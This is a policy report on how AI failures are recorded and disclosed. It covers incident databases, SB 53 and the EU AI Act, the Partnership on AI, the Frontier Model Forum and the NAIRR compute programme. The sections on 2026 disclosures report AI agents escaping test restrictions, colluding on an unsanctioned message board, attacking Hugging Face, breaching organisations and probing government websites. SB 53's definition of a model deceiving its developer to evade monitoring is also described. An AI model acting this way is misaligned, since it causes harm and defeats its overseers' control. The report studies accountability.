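When an AI system fails during a test, its developer may be the only one who finds out. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to share AI incidents, defined as undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm. A developer could publish a case study of what went wrong and what it had done to prevent a repeat, as Microsoft did after its chatbot Tay misbehaved.

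### The cost of reporting

Brundage and colleagues thought developers had an incentive to publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures, which gave the public a skewed picture of the risks. Sharing failures is also a collective action problem.

Suppose five developers each have one failure to report. A company that reports loses 3 in reputation, and each of the other four gains 1 from the lesson. If all five report, each gains 4 and loses 3, so all are better off. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report gains 4 and loses nothing. Anonymity might reduce the loss from 3 to 1, but a company would still do slightly better by keeping quiet. If only companies that report can also read the others' reports, a company that reports comes out 3 ahead, while one that keeps quiet gains nothing.

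Even under that rule, a company could submit a trivial failure and hide a serious one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that regular sharing would not prove that a developer had shared everything.

They thought a sharing scheme would need a neutral body to remove the companies' names, a secure platform to store the reports, money to publicise the scheme, and researchers to look for patterns. They also asked developers to commit publicly to a routine procedure, because regular sharing is more likely to become a norm than occasional sharing. But anonymity is harder to provide in a small industry. If only five companies can train a certain kind of model, a detailed report about one of those models may reveal who made it.

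### How aviation protects people who report

In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports before adding them to a database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, may not use the reports as evidence for penalties unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years.

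*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. Industries such as aviation study near misses because they reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

Copying the aviation scheme would not be enough to get AI developers to share their failures. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but Brundage and colleagues expected the company itself to report. A pilot also mainly fears the regulator, which can promise leniency. An AI developer in 2020 had more to fear from journalists, customers and people who might sue, and no agency could promise that they would be lenient.

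### The AI Incident Database

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database partly on aviation's public records of accidents and incidents. An accident involves serious damage or loss of life, while an incident only makes an accident much more likely. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone. McGregor partly credited these records for an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Aircraft and training also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the records contributed.

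His other model was a public list of software vulnerabilities that numbers each one so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The AI Incident Database likewise numbers each incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. It attaches reports to each incident, such as news articles or academic papers. When McGregor described the database, it held over 1,000 reports, including 18 on Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Keeping several reports lets readers compare accounts when people disagree, as they did about how far technology or human error caused the crashes.

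McGregor hoped that developers would search the database before launching a product. A company planning an automatic translation feature could find the case of a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It might then decide to label its translations clearly as machine-generated.

The Partnership on AI originally sponsored the AI Incident Database, which now names the Responsible AI Collaborative as its steward. The change ended an awkward arrangement in which a body funded by technology companies kept the record of their failures, but it did not solve the database's funding problem. In a 2026 post, the AI Incident Database said it needed lasting funding as well as project grants, and announced a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations. Partners get early access to the data and a say in the database's development.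 They have good reason to want a thorough record, but they may care most about the incidents that worry their clients.

The database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Of the 148 incidents added in the previous three months, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 concerned political influence, and 11 concerned AI agents and cybersecurity. Many of the titles describe a voice or video only as "purportedly" made with AI. In such cases the developer may not know that anyone misused its product, so developers' own reports, even if honest, could not replace a database built on outside reports.

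### How the collections differ

Three other collections cover some of the same ground. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Its scope is wider and can include controversies about how a company trained its model. In May 2024 it had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Both draw mainly on news and trade media (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025).

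The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could have; and events that are neither.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs a reporting scheme for attacks on AI systems. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of ways to report AI flaws, MITRE's form accepts reports about any vendor's systems. The scheme comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues proposed, because it anonymises what it shares, but it leaves out failures that happen without an attacker.

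| Collection | Main source | What it includes | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Press reports that editors review | Alleged harms and near harms | Numbered up to 1618 in July 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Press reports that editors review | Incidents and controversies | 905 in May 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Automated search of the news | Incidents and hazards | About 19,565 in December 2026 |
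| MITRE | Reports sent through a form | Attacks on AI systems | – |

The OECD total looks far larger partly because it combines incidents with hazards. The same event can also appear in it more than once.

In August 2025, for example, a robotaxi made by Zoox crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 1539, because it includes near harms even if nobody was hurt. Under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard, unless it caused an injury or some other actual harm. The OECD's software would first classify the event from a summary and then classify each article about it. If two out of three articles seemed to describe a hazard, the event would become a hazard whatever the summary suggested. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so an article published weeks later, for example about a recall, would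 probably become a separate entry. An editor at the AI Incident Database could attach the same article to incident 1539.

Someone counting incidents could therefore find one in the first database and none in the second, while someone counting all entries could find one in the first and two in the second.

Collections can also differ over who was responsible for an incident. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as "deployers". In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assigned responsibility themselves using the EU's legal definitions, instead of relying on such labels. They also combined three databases and removed hazards and duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD and 2,872 from the other two databases.

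### What the counts can show

TIME reporter Booth (2026), citing the AI Incident Database, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. The increase does not mean that AI became more dangerous to use.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how often someone reports the harm. Two years of growth at 50% multiply a count by 2.25. The count would grow just as much if use doubled, each use became 25% less likely to cause harm, and the share of harms that reached the press rose by half. In that case, AI would have become safer to use while the number of people harmed still rose by 50%. (McGregor co-wrote this warning about counts like those from his own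 database.)

Comparing incidents with all news about AI is one way to adjust for growing coverage. OECD researchers reported in January that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all the AI-related events they detected (OECD, 2026). This finding weakens the case for a surge in danger, but the adjustment is crude. If newspapers print many more stories about AI companies' stock prices, incidents will make up a smaller share of the news even if more people are being hurt. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper from February 2026, more cautiously describes its findings as shifts in media coverage.

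Editors also affect the counts. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. This produced a cluster of Kosovan incidents, which he warned readers not to treat as a measure of how common such harm is there. The totals for earlier years also change when editors add old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

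Entries in the AI Incident Database also vary widely in how many cases of harm they cover. For chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries for 2024, which described one death each, and twelve for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Some of the twelve described a single person, while others were based on broad warnings or statistics, including a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that publishes figures about its own product can therefore change the estimated total more than many news stories do, and may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

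News-based databases also tend to miss slow or widespread harms and events that the English-language press doesn't cover. They are useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened, and at least how many times, but they are poor evidence of which developer is safest.

Incidents are also hard to classify consistently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read the reports on ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was only 0.31 on how severe the harm was and 0.56 on how risky the system was under EU law. Four of the eight language models tested did worse than chance on the EU question, measured against the experts' final, agreed answers. With clearer instructions, the best model matched the level of agreement between the experts, but the researchers had written those instructions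 after seeing its mistakes on the same ten incidents. They planned a larger trial.

Allmendinger and colleagues got much better agreement, 0.92 between a language model and a person on 100 incidents. They used a detailed codebook and asked about the type of harm and who was involved, but not about its severity. Statistics on the kinds of incidents may therefore be more reliable than statistics on their severity.

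There is less evidence on whether developers learn from the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a study by Rao and colleagues that compared recorded incidents with model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and risks. Developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, even though scams are among the most common entries in the AI Incident Database. This suggests that many developers don't consult the records when they list risks, or think fraud is someone else's responsibility.

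### Disclosure by developers themselves

A public database of AI failures depends on someone disclosing them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that developers have far more of the information needed to find the cause of a failure, including records of which tools they gave a system. Developers also have poor incentives to share this information, and they miss some failures themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

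Allmendinger and colleagues searched companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for disclosures. They could match 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after each incident, and the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. Half of the incidents were of a type the company had never listed as a risk. Filings covered the risk types behind 67% of technical failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

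The 1.7% is a minimum estimate of how often companies disclosed failures, because these filings are for investors, and a company could have described the same failure on its website. The study also left out companies not registered with the commission, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Google's parent, Alphabet. But the pattern resembles the one in the chemical industry, where a voluntary programme seemed to reduce accidents but not pollution.

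The incidents of 2026 are a better test of the leading developers.

| Incident | When the developer found out | First public account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites, summer | By 25 September | OpenAI, by 25 September |
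| OpenAI's agent escapes its restrictions, 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI, by 25 September |

Hugging Face was the first to reveal that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended, and published a technical report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack. METR's own investigation, published the same day, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could detect an intruder, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to produce this account.

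OpenAI's report is therefore good evidence that a developer will explain a failure in detail once others know about it, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have announced the attack if Hugging Face had not.

Anthropic's announcement on 30 July is more encouraging. Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and a malicious software package that one model published had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic was the first to reveal this, but it did so two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when being caught hiding a similar breach would have looked especially bad. The earliest test was in April, at least three months before the announcement.

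OpenAI disclosed the 20 September escape within five days. At about the same time, it revealed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The difference in speed suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to disclose incidents, or that it had no fixed deadline for doing so. A published deadline would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI met it.

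### Legal duties to report

Several laws now require developers to report certain failures to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues compared the laws' definitions of these failures, which are mostly narrower than the databases'. The EU's AI Act excludes near misses and defines a serious incident as one that involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

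California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at the largest developers. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law therefore covers one kind of near miss, because no one has to be hurt for such deception to count. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of that act had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

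| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
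| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the individual reports. California's office is due to release an annual summary from 2027, without company names. Keeping the reports secret may make developers more willing to give details, as Brundage and colleagues expected, but it also prevents other developers from learning much from them. Mengesha and colleagues noted that no one in Europe has a mandate to combine the reports that different authorities receive.

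SB 53 might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would have had to count as deception of OpenAI. The agents used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, but lawyers could dispute whether this was deception and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the law might not cover one of the most serious known incidents, it will miss many smaller ones from which developers could learn.

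Evidence from mining suggests that publishing safety records can itself improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Regulators already had those records, so the improvement probably came from investors and the public seeing them more easily.

### Uptake

| Practice | Grade | Required by law |
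| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitting their own incidents to public databases | Not taken up | No |
| Publishing accounts of their own failures | Piloted | No, although some must go to the authorities |
| Sharing incidents confidentially with other developers | Piloted | No |

The databases are well established, but volunteers, editors and software fill them mostly from press reports. Published accounts get the grade "piloted" because the strongest examples came from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, within a few months of each other. MITRE runs a scheme for confidential sharing, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have a sharing agreement, but outsiders cannot see how often developers use either to report their own failures.

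California's annual summaries could provide a first check on how many incidents developers keep from the public. If the state received twelve reports of critical safety incidents in a year and developers had publicly described only four incidents that met the definition, at least eight would have stayed secret. The comparison would still miss any incident that a developer didn't notice or decided not to report to the state.

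## Whether a common industry body could set norms

Developers that want to share information about failures in confidence, or to agree on a common standard, need an organization to coordinate them. The Partnership on AI, which includes some of the industry's critics, could in principle do this for both purposes. So could the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only companies that build the most advanced models.

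### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). In 2024 it had 126 partners in 16 countries.

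Companies and charitable foundations fund the Partnership. In December 2025 its board had 17 directors. The chair worked at Apple, and other directors came from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and universities. None came from Anthropic or xAI, two of the five leading developers.

The Partnership asks little of its members. They endorse tenets such as trying to make AI benefit as many people as possible and opposing uses that violate human rights. Brundage and colleagues had found principles of this kind too vague to check. Even the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was more specific. The Partnership does not inspect its members' systems, has no known power to fine them, and is not known to have expelled a company for its conduct.

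The Partnership can therefore change what companies do only by persuading them, and in 2020 one member, the international digital rights organisation Access Now, concluded that it had failed. Access Now had joined about a year earlier, and wrote in a post about joining, *Artificial intelligence*, that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. In its resignation letter of October 2020, it wrote that civil society had an increasingly small role in the Partnership, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technology for mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would support one.

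Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She said its work had already led companies to make some "incremental choices", such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also cited its work on fairness but declined to name the companies involved, so outsiders could not check that claim, though it may well have been true.

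Lyons said of facial recognition that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact. The ACLU and other members were campaigning for bans, while Amazon and Microsoft, also members, sold the technology. The Partnership published an educational guide and took no position. It had criticised software that scores defendants before trial, which none of its major member companies sold. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and open disagreement among members could explain the lack of a position on facial recognition as well as deference to funders could.

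Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018, the first Chinese company to do so, and left in 2020. Press reports cited the cost of membership, though relations between the United States and China were strained at the time. Without Baidu, the Partnership had a weaker claim to speak for developers worldwide.

### From model cards to system cards

The Partnership's best claim to have influenced developers is in documentation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each model. It would explain what the model was for, which uses the developers advised against, what data they had used, and how well the model worked for different groups of people.

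The last item is important because an average can hide a failure. A model that is wrong 3% of the time for nine-tenths of the people it assesses and 23% of the time for the rest has an overall error rate of only 5%. In one of the paper's examples, separate results for each group showed that smile-detection software was especially likely to label older men as smiling when they were not.

The Partnership started a project called ABOUT ML in 2019 to turn such proposals into common practice. Researchers had already designed several formats, including datasheets for datasets and IBM's factsheets for AI services. The Partnership's staff used these to draft guidance, asked for public comment, and revised the draft with a steering committee from companies, universities and civil society. The guidance lists questions for teams to answer at each stage, from collecting data to maintaining a finished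 system. The Partnership wanted teams to keep these records as they worked. For example, a team that notices before training that its photographs include few old people can collect more, instead of only reporting the gap at release.

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019 and a much longer "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023. A system card covers the safeguards and the product around a model as well as the model itself. Meta had used the term in 2022 for explanations of how its software ranks posts. OpenAI acknowledged both model cards and earlier system cards as inspirations, which is unusually direct evidence that a proposal from this period affected what a leading developer did. The evidence that ABOUT ML influenced developers is circumstantial. Google, Meta and OpenAI all belonged to the Partnership while it promoted documentation, but they could have adopted the cards without it,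 since Google researchers had helped to invent them.

Developers now use the cards mainly to report dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and how well their safeguards work, and give less space to errors that affect some groups more than others. The cards have also grown longer. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) referred Congress to pages 48 and 49 of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview for the results of one set of hacking tests. More detail lets specialists examine a company's reasoning, but a buyer comparing two models may learn less from two long cards with different tests than from two short ones with the same table.

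Documentation qualifies as "common" because all five leading developers have published cards documenting their major models. However, Google and xAI have sometimes published them weeks after release, and each company decides what to include. California also requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the EU requires technical documentation, much of which goes only to regulators and business customers.

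### The 2023 deployment guidance

In October 2023 the Partnership published draft guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer selects its type of model and planned release, and gets a list drawn from 22 recommendations. The list is shorter for a narrow model for research than for a frontier model for the public. The Partnership advised developers of frontier models to begin with restricted access, and to consider publishing the weights only after they were confident in their risk management.

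There seems to be no public list of companies that follow this guidance. The Partnership had more success earlier that year in getting public support for its framework for AI-generated images, video and sound, which Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and others backed by name at its launch. Named supporters can be embarrassed if they break their word, but a company that only helped draft guidance has not promised to follow it.

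Meta illustrates the difficulty. One of its executives sits on the Partnership's board, and in July 2024 the company published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model. This may have gone against the guidance, depending on whether the model counted as a frontier model and whether Meta had managed its risks well enough by then. The Partnership left both judgements to Meta.

In 2026 the Partnership was still a place for companies and civil society to discuss AI and write guidance together. But when leading developers wanted common safety standards that September, they planned a new organisation instead of asking the Partnership to set them.

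### A forum for developers alone

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to Vumetric's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic Launch Frontier Model Forum to Promote Safe AI* (2023), they promised to build a public library of solutions and secure ways to share information about risks with one another and with governments. Amazon and Meta joined later. xAI is the only one of the five leading developers outside the Forum, and neither Mistral nor DeepSeek belongs to it.

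Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. Philanthropists contributed some of the money in its safety fund. The Forum also publishes technical papers on topics such as how to set danger thresholds in a company's safety framework and how to report tests for biological risks. These papers could help members describe their tests in similar terms, which is badly needed in system cards.

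The Forum has the same tax status as a trade association, but it has a policy against lobbying. Meserole said he would therefore not advocate specific policies, but he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to tell one another.

All of the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes what it covers:

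- flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt its training data
- attempts to manipulate a model or gain access to it without permission
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow, focusing on risks to national security and public safety. A biased hiring tool would therefore fall outside it, though many of the Partnership's members could consider such a tool a serious matter.

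### What the members have shared

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried briefings on work its members were publishing. It named two cases, Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models, and said it had helped notify researchers at the other companies. These briefings may have saved time, but a company gives up little by telling rivals about something it is publishing anyway.

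In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared every kind of information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop test data and advice on questions, for instance in biology, that could serve either research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum.

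The update includes no count of reports and no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The Forum could publish a count without revealing any jailbreak, as with OpenAI's biology bounty. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists at least seven reports on misuse that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025. Outsiders can read and criticise those reports, but they have to rely on the Forum's own account of the private exchange.

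One later case suggests that members cooperate most readily against a common rival. Armbruster Brand's *Frontier Model Forum*, a secondhand account that cites Bloomberg, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing ways to detect "distillation attacks" by Chinese developers. Such an attack copies some of a stronger model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Meserole argued that the copies lack the original's safeguards, which is a real danger. But the copying also threatens the three companies' sales, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share a warning if doing so cost them money.

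The agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 were a harder case. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of developments that September, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Forum, confirmed failures to contain their models. A warning from the first company to notice such a failure could have led the others to check their own tests. It is not publicly known whether any company gave one. The agreement might not cover such a warning, because a badly configured test is a fault in the developer's procedures and not clearly a flaw in the model.

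The Forum keeps this exchange separate from reports that the law requires. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum said it had no part in mandatory reporting and advised against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties. Companies would probably share less if every message to a rival could become a report to a regulator. But the separation also means a regulator may never learn of a danger that six companies have discussed.

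The Forum has also not yet kept governments well informed, which was part of its founding purpose. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of the newest models had followed a predictable trend, but that policymakers' awareness of it had been relatively low. He was arguing for stronger channels between industry and government, but the Forum had by then existed for nearly three years.

### Breadth, secrecy and force

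If every member of a body must accept a proposal, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, a body of six will adopt about 74% of proposals and a body of 126 about one in 640. Real organisations seldom require everyone's consent, and members often think alike, but the calculation helps explain why broad bodies tend to publish guidance that few of their members would object to. Lyons similarly said that the search for consensus among diverse voices could not be rushed.

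A small body of developers avoids much of this delay, and its members can discuss a dangerous flaw that they could not safely describe to 126 organisations. But if they all prefer a weak standard, none of them has a reason to object, and the people most likely to notice harms from surveillance or biased software are not members. Even by its own aims, the Forum leaves some dangers uncovered. If a jailbreak works on every company's models, warning six companies does not protect the users of a seventh.

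Neither design solves the problem of enforcement. The nuclear industry's INPO was also narrow, but it inspected its members and could rely on a regulator and insurers to punish bad results. The Forum is narrow but has neither inspections nor that outside backing. In September 2026, three of its members began planning something closer to INPO.

OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese account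 of The Information's report, lists the body's planned tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, certifying auditors, and specifying how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 126 companies, non-profits and academic bodies in 2024 | Six developers | Undecided; three developers are planning it |
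| Main work | Guidance and discussion | Confidential sharing, research funding and technical papers | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Checks on members | None known | None known | Outside tests and certified auditors |
| Penalties | None known | None known | Not settled |

The companies took FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. It can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a government agency supervises it. The Standards Authority would start without any of this. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that its enforcement powers were still undefined, and that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. They gave up on federal oversight after a draft executive order failed to win enough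 support in the Trump administration. According to 李, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea.

The first assessments were not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though they could be included later if one of their models passed a certain threshold. Some in the industry feared that the founders would use the standards to keep competitors out. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes create an organisation mainly to have an answer when people worry. By early December there was no reliable report that the Authority had opened. Meanwhile, the White House had got the signatories of its own voluntary accord to agree to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*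 (2026).

### Grading the forum proposal

Four of the five leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they talk and exchange some information. Developers have not taken up the idea of a common body that sets standards and holds its members to them. No law requires developers to join either kind of body.

Membership in the Forum is weak evidence of its influence. The Forum could publish more useful evidence without disclosing any flaws. Suppose a member reports a jailbreak, the other five try it, and four find that it works on their own models. If three of those four fix the problem within a month, the Forum could add those three fixes to an annual total without naming the companies. Each company would also need to record whether it already knew of the flaw, so that the total excludes repairs it would have made anyway.

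Evidence that the Partnership had made a difference would have to be a decision that went against a member's immediate interest. If Google had postponed a model's release because the model did not meet one of the Partnership's 22 recommendations, for example, dated internal messages would show the change and the reason. Journalists rarely see such messages, but METR's staff embedded at Anthropic could ask for the records of a few important release decisions and report whether a warning from the Forum or advice from the Partnership had affected them.

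## Whether academics got computing power and better tools for checking claims

Few academics will ever work inside an AI company. Those outside can test some of a company's claims about a model if they can run it themselves, but the largest models need more chips than most university laboratories own.

Brundage and colleagues therefore asked governments in 2020 to give academics substantially more computing power, so that people with no financial stake in the answer could check developers' claims. They had four uses in mind:

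- building open-source alternatives to commercial systems
- running a copy of a commercial model locally, which can uncover faults that remote testing misses
- using AI to search automatically for another system's faults
- repeating a company's work to see whether it needed as much computing power as the company said.

They acknowledged that running a model takes less computing power than training it, so someone checking a developer's claims may not need as much as the developer has. They also thought companies' donations to universities were an unreliable substitute, because these donations depend on how well the donor's business is doing.

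Governments have other reasons to buy computers for universities, such as training workers, speeding up medical research or keeping ahead of China. The same computers can serve all of these purposes, but computing time spent on cancer research does not help test developers' claims. The amount of computing provided is therefore only indirect evidence that this proposal took hold.

### The American research resource

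Brundage and colleagues cited several earlier advocates of the proposal, including John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and Li became one of its 12 members. The 2020 report was therefore at most one of several influences.

The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, came out in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and software, with a new investment of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. The organisation running the resource would need another $55 million to $65 million a year. The plan mentioned AI auditing and testing among the fields that would benefit, but its main goals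 were broader, such as spurring innovation and bringing more kinds of people into AI research.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency in charge, began with a pilot in January 2024, built largely from donations and machines it already had. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

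In September 2026 NSF started to turn the pilot into a permanent service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would receive $35 million over five years to run the service. That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest figure in the task force's plan. NSF had also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (CC Daily, 2026) explains that the hubs' partners must find the computers themselves, while NSF pays for coordination and training. Full proposals were due on 4 November.

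It is hard to tell how much public money has gone into NAIRR's computers. NSF's budget document *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requests $655 million for all of the agency's AI work in 2026, with no separate line for NAIRR. The task force's plan would have cost about $433 million a year, or two-thirds of that. The White House looks unlikely to provide more money. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the administration requested about $4 billion for all of NSF in 2027, less than half of what Congress provided for 2026.

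The proposed CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR by law, which would make it harder for an administration to abandon. The bill has sponsors from both parties and support from industry groups, but earlier attempts to pass it failed, and senators reintroduced it in 2026.

### What the American computers can do

*The NAIRR Pilot*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, estimates that the pilot's machines could together perform about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, at the start. That equals roughly 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies were then buying. Meta alone planned to buy over 350,000 by the end of 2024. One supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the pilot's capacity and was due to close that October. The other original machines were equivalent to only about 625 H100s.

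Researchers could use these machines for only part of the year. CSET estimated that AI projects received enough time for 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 31 times that total. If all the original machines had worked on nothing else at full speed, they would have needed 307 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Chips rarely exceed about 40% of full speed in training, so two years is more realistic.

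In July 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park donated a million hours on H100 chips to the pilot (Brooks 2025). By CSET's conversion rate, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as much as the whole original allocation, but 114 of the chips could supply it in a year.

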